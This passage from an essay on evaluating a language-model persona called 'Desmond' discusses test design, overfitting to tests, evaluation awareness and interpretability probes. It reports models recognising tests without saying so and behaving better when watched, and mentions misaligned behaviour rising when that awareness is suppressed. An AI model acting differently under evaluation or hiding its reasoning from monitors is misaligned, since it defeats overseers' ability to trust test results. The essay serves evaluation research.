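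A score that rewards distance from the archive has a different weakness, because a developer can improve it by raising the model's sampling temperature. The tests should therefore use surprisal only to describe a departure, without awarding points for it. The paired situations already provide some protection. Half of them give Desmond no reason to abandon secrecy, and a model that departs from his habits in those situations lowers its effect score.

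Many comparisons produce lucky passes. Suppose a tester calculates 20 independent scores, each of which a replayer has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Requiring a 0.25% chance for each score brings this down to about 5%. The same problem arises when a developer tries 50 prompts for Desmond and reports only the best one. Outsiders can't correct for the other 49 unless they know about them. The remedy is to register one main score and one version of the system beforehand, then repeat any success on 40 new pairs.

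### Developers who train for the test

If this protocol became well known, developers could generate thousands of invented people, stories and paired situations, and fine-tune a model on them until it reliably showed revision. Testing the model on new situations, written after the developer has frozen the system, would expose the crudest version of this training. If the effect of the reason is 54 points on situations like the published ones and 15 on a new kind of situation, the model has mostly learned the format.

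Training that also works on new cases is harder to judge. A model that has learned to reconsider its principles whenever it hears a good reason has acquired something close to the capacity being tested, much as a child does from being taught to argue. The controls help because a trained habit of being moved by stories should also appear in other negotiators' personas, but they can mislead because a real ability to revise would appear there too. The content of the revisions should differ between personas. Desmond might come to favour telling people who are about to act, while a negotiator who had once lost a strike through a leak might keep the secret and ask the other side to sign sooner.

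Developers could at least say which tests they built before training. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. The revision also warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Models that recognise an evaluation

A model given eighty neat dilemmas about secrecy may detect that they are a test, because they don't look like an old man's correspondence. It may then respond more thoughtfully than it does in ordinary use, or keep more strictly to its character.

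Current base models often notice that they are being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers in 2025 that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. In September 2026, the news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, had found such awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of it in OpenAI's own tests in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes those tests and adds that GPT-6 Astra was already aware of many evaluations without mentioning it. The tester therefore can't rely on the model of Desmond to say when a question looks artificial.

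The best behavioural remedy is to make the test part of ordinary use by spreading the test situations over weeks, among requests about pensions and grandchildren. The tester can then use another language model to try to pick out the test messages from the real ones. If it does so better than chance, the model of Desmond may be able to as well. Failure is only moderately reassuring, because a more capable base model might detect what the checking model missed.

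### What more data could cure

Several of these problems could be solved largely with money and patience. More situations, runs and judges would reduce chance errors, giving a more reliable estimate of the noise floor, narrower margins of error around the effects and a fairer choice of strangers for the controls. A continuous supply of new situations would make training for the test less effective, and careful rewriting would remove most hints.

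Other limits apply to any behavioural test, however many answers it collects. If a Desmond who reasons and a base model that reasons about what Desmond would say give the same answers in every situation, no behavioural test can tell them apart. Nor can one show whether a memory designer planned a change that would look the same if Ruth's story alone had caused it, though the designer's records might. Asking more questions can't rule out a model that recognises every test and always behaves well in one, because it would recognise the new questions as tests too. And if nobody ever told the real Desmond Ruth's story, behavioural tests can't establish what he would have thought of it.

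### Looking inside the model

Inspecting the base model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, could help with some of these problems, most clearly with the model recognising a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests dropped to 0%. The rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations that corresponded to awareness of being evaluated. A tester could do the same to the model of Desmond and see whether it still revises its position on secrecy. The correction was only partial in Claude's case, so an unchanged result would not prove that the model had treated the questions as real.

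Inspection could also test whether the reason the model gives is the one that affected its advice. The model of Desmond may write that it thought of Ruth, but written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what a network computes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The tester could look for the model's internal representation of "this person is about to do something irreversible", suppress it, and count how often the model still advises disclosure. For comparison, she should also suppress a random direction of the same size, because any large enough disturbance might change the advice.

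Success depends on finding the right representation, and attempts to do so have a mixed record. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that in 2024 and 2025, teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to stand for "God" might also respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

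Newer methods do better. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that translates activations into readable text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading the concepts a model is using mid-computation. They explain that noisy positions in the text had corrupted the averages used in the earlier version, and they call their result preliminary. Goodfire estimates from early audits that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main function. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but rejects the claim that interpretability will soon be solved.

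Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In a test of Desmond, these tools could strengthen or weaken a case already built on the behavioural scores. An outside tester would also need access to the network, which in practice requires an open base model or the developer's cooperation.

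Even a reliable tool might not settle whose reasoning it had found. Suppose it showed that Ruth's story was active when the model advised disclosure, and that suppressing the story brought the secrecy back. The story would then have caused the change, but a base model working as an author would also use it to decide what its character should say next. Researchers have no agreed way to tell from the activations whether reasoning belongs to the author or to Desmond.
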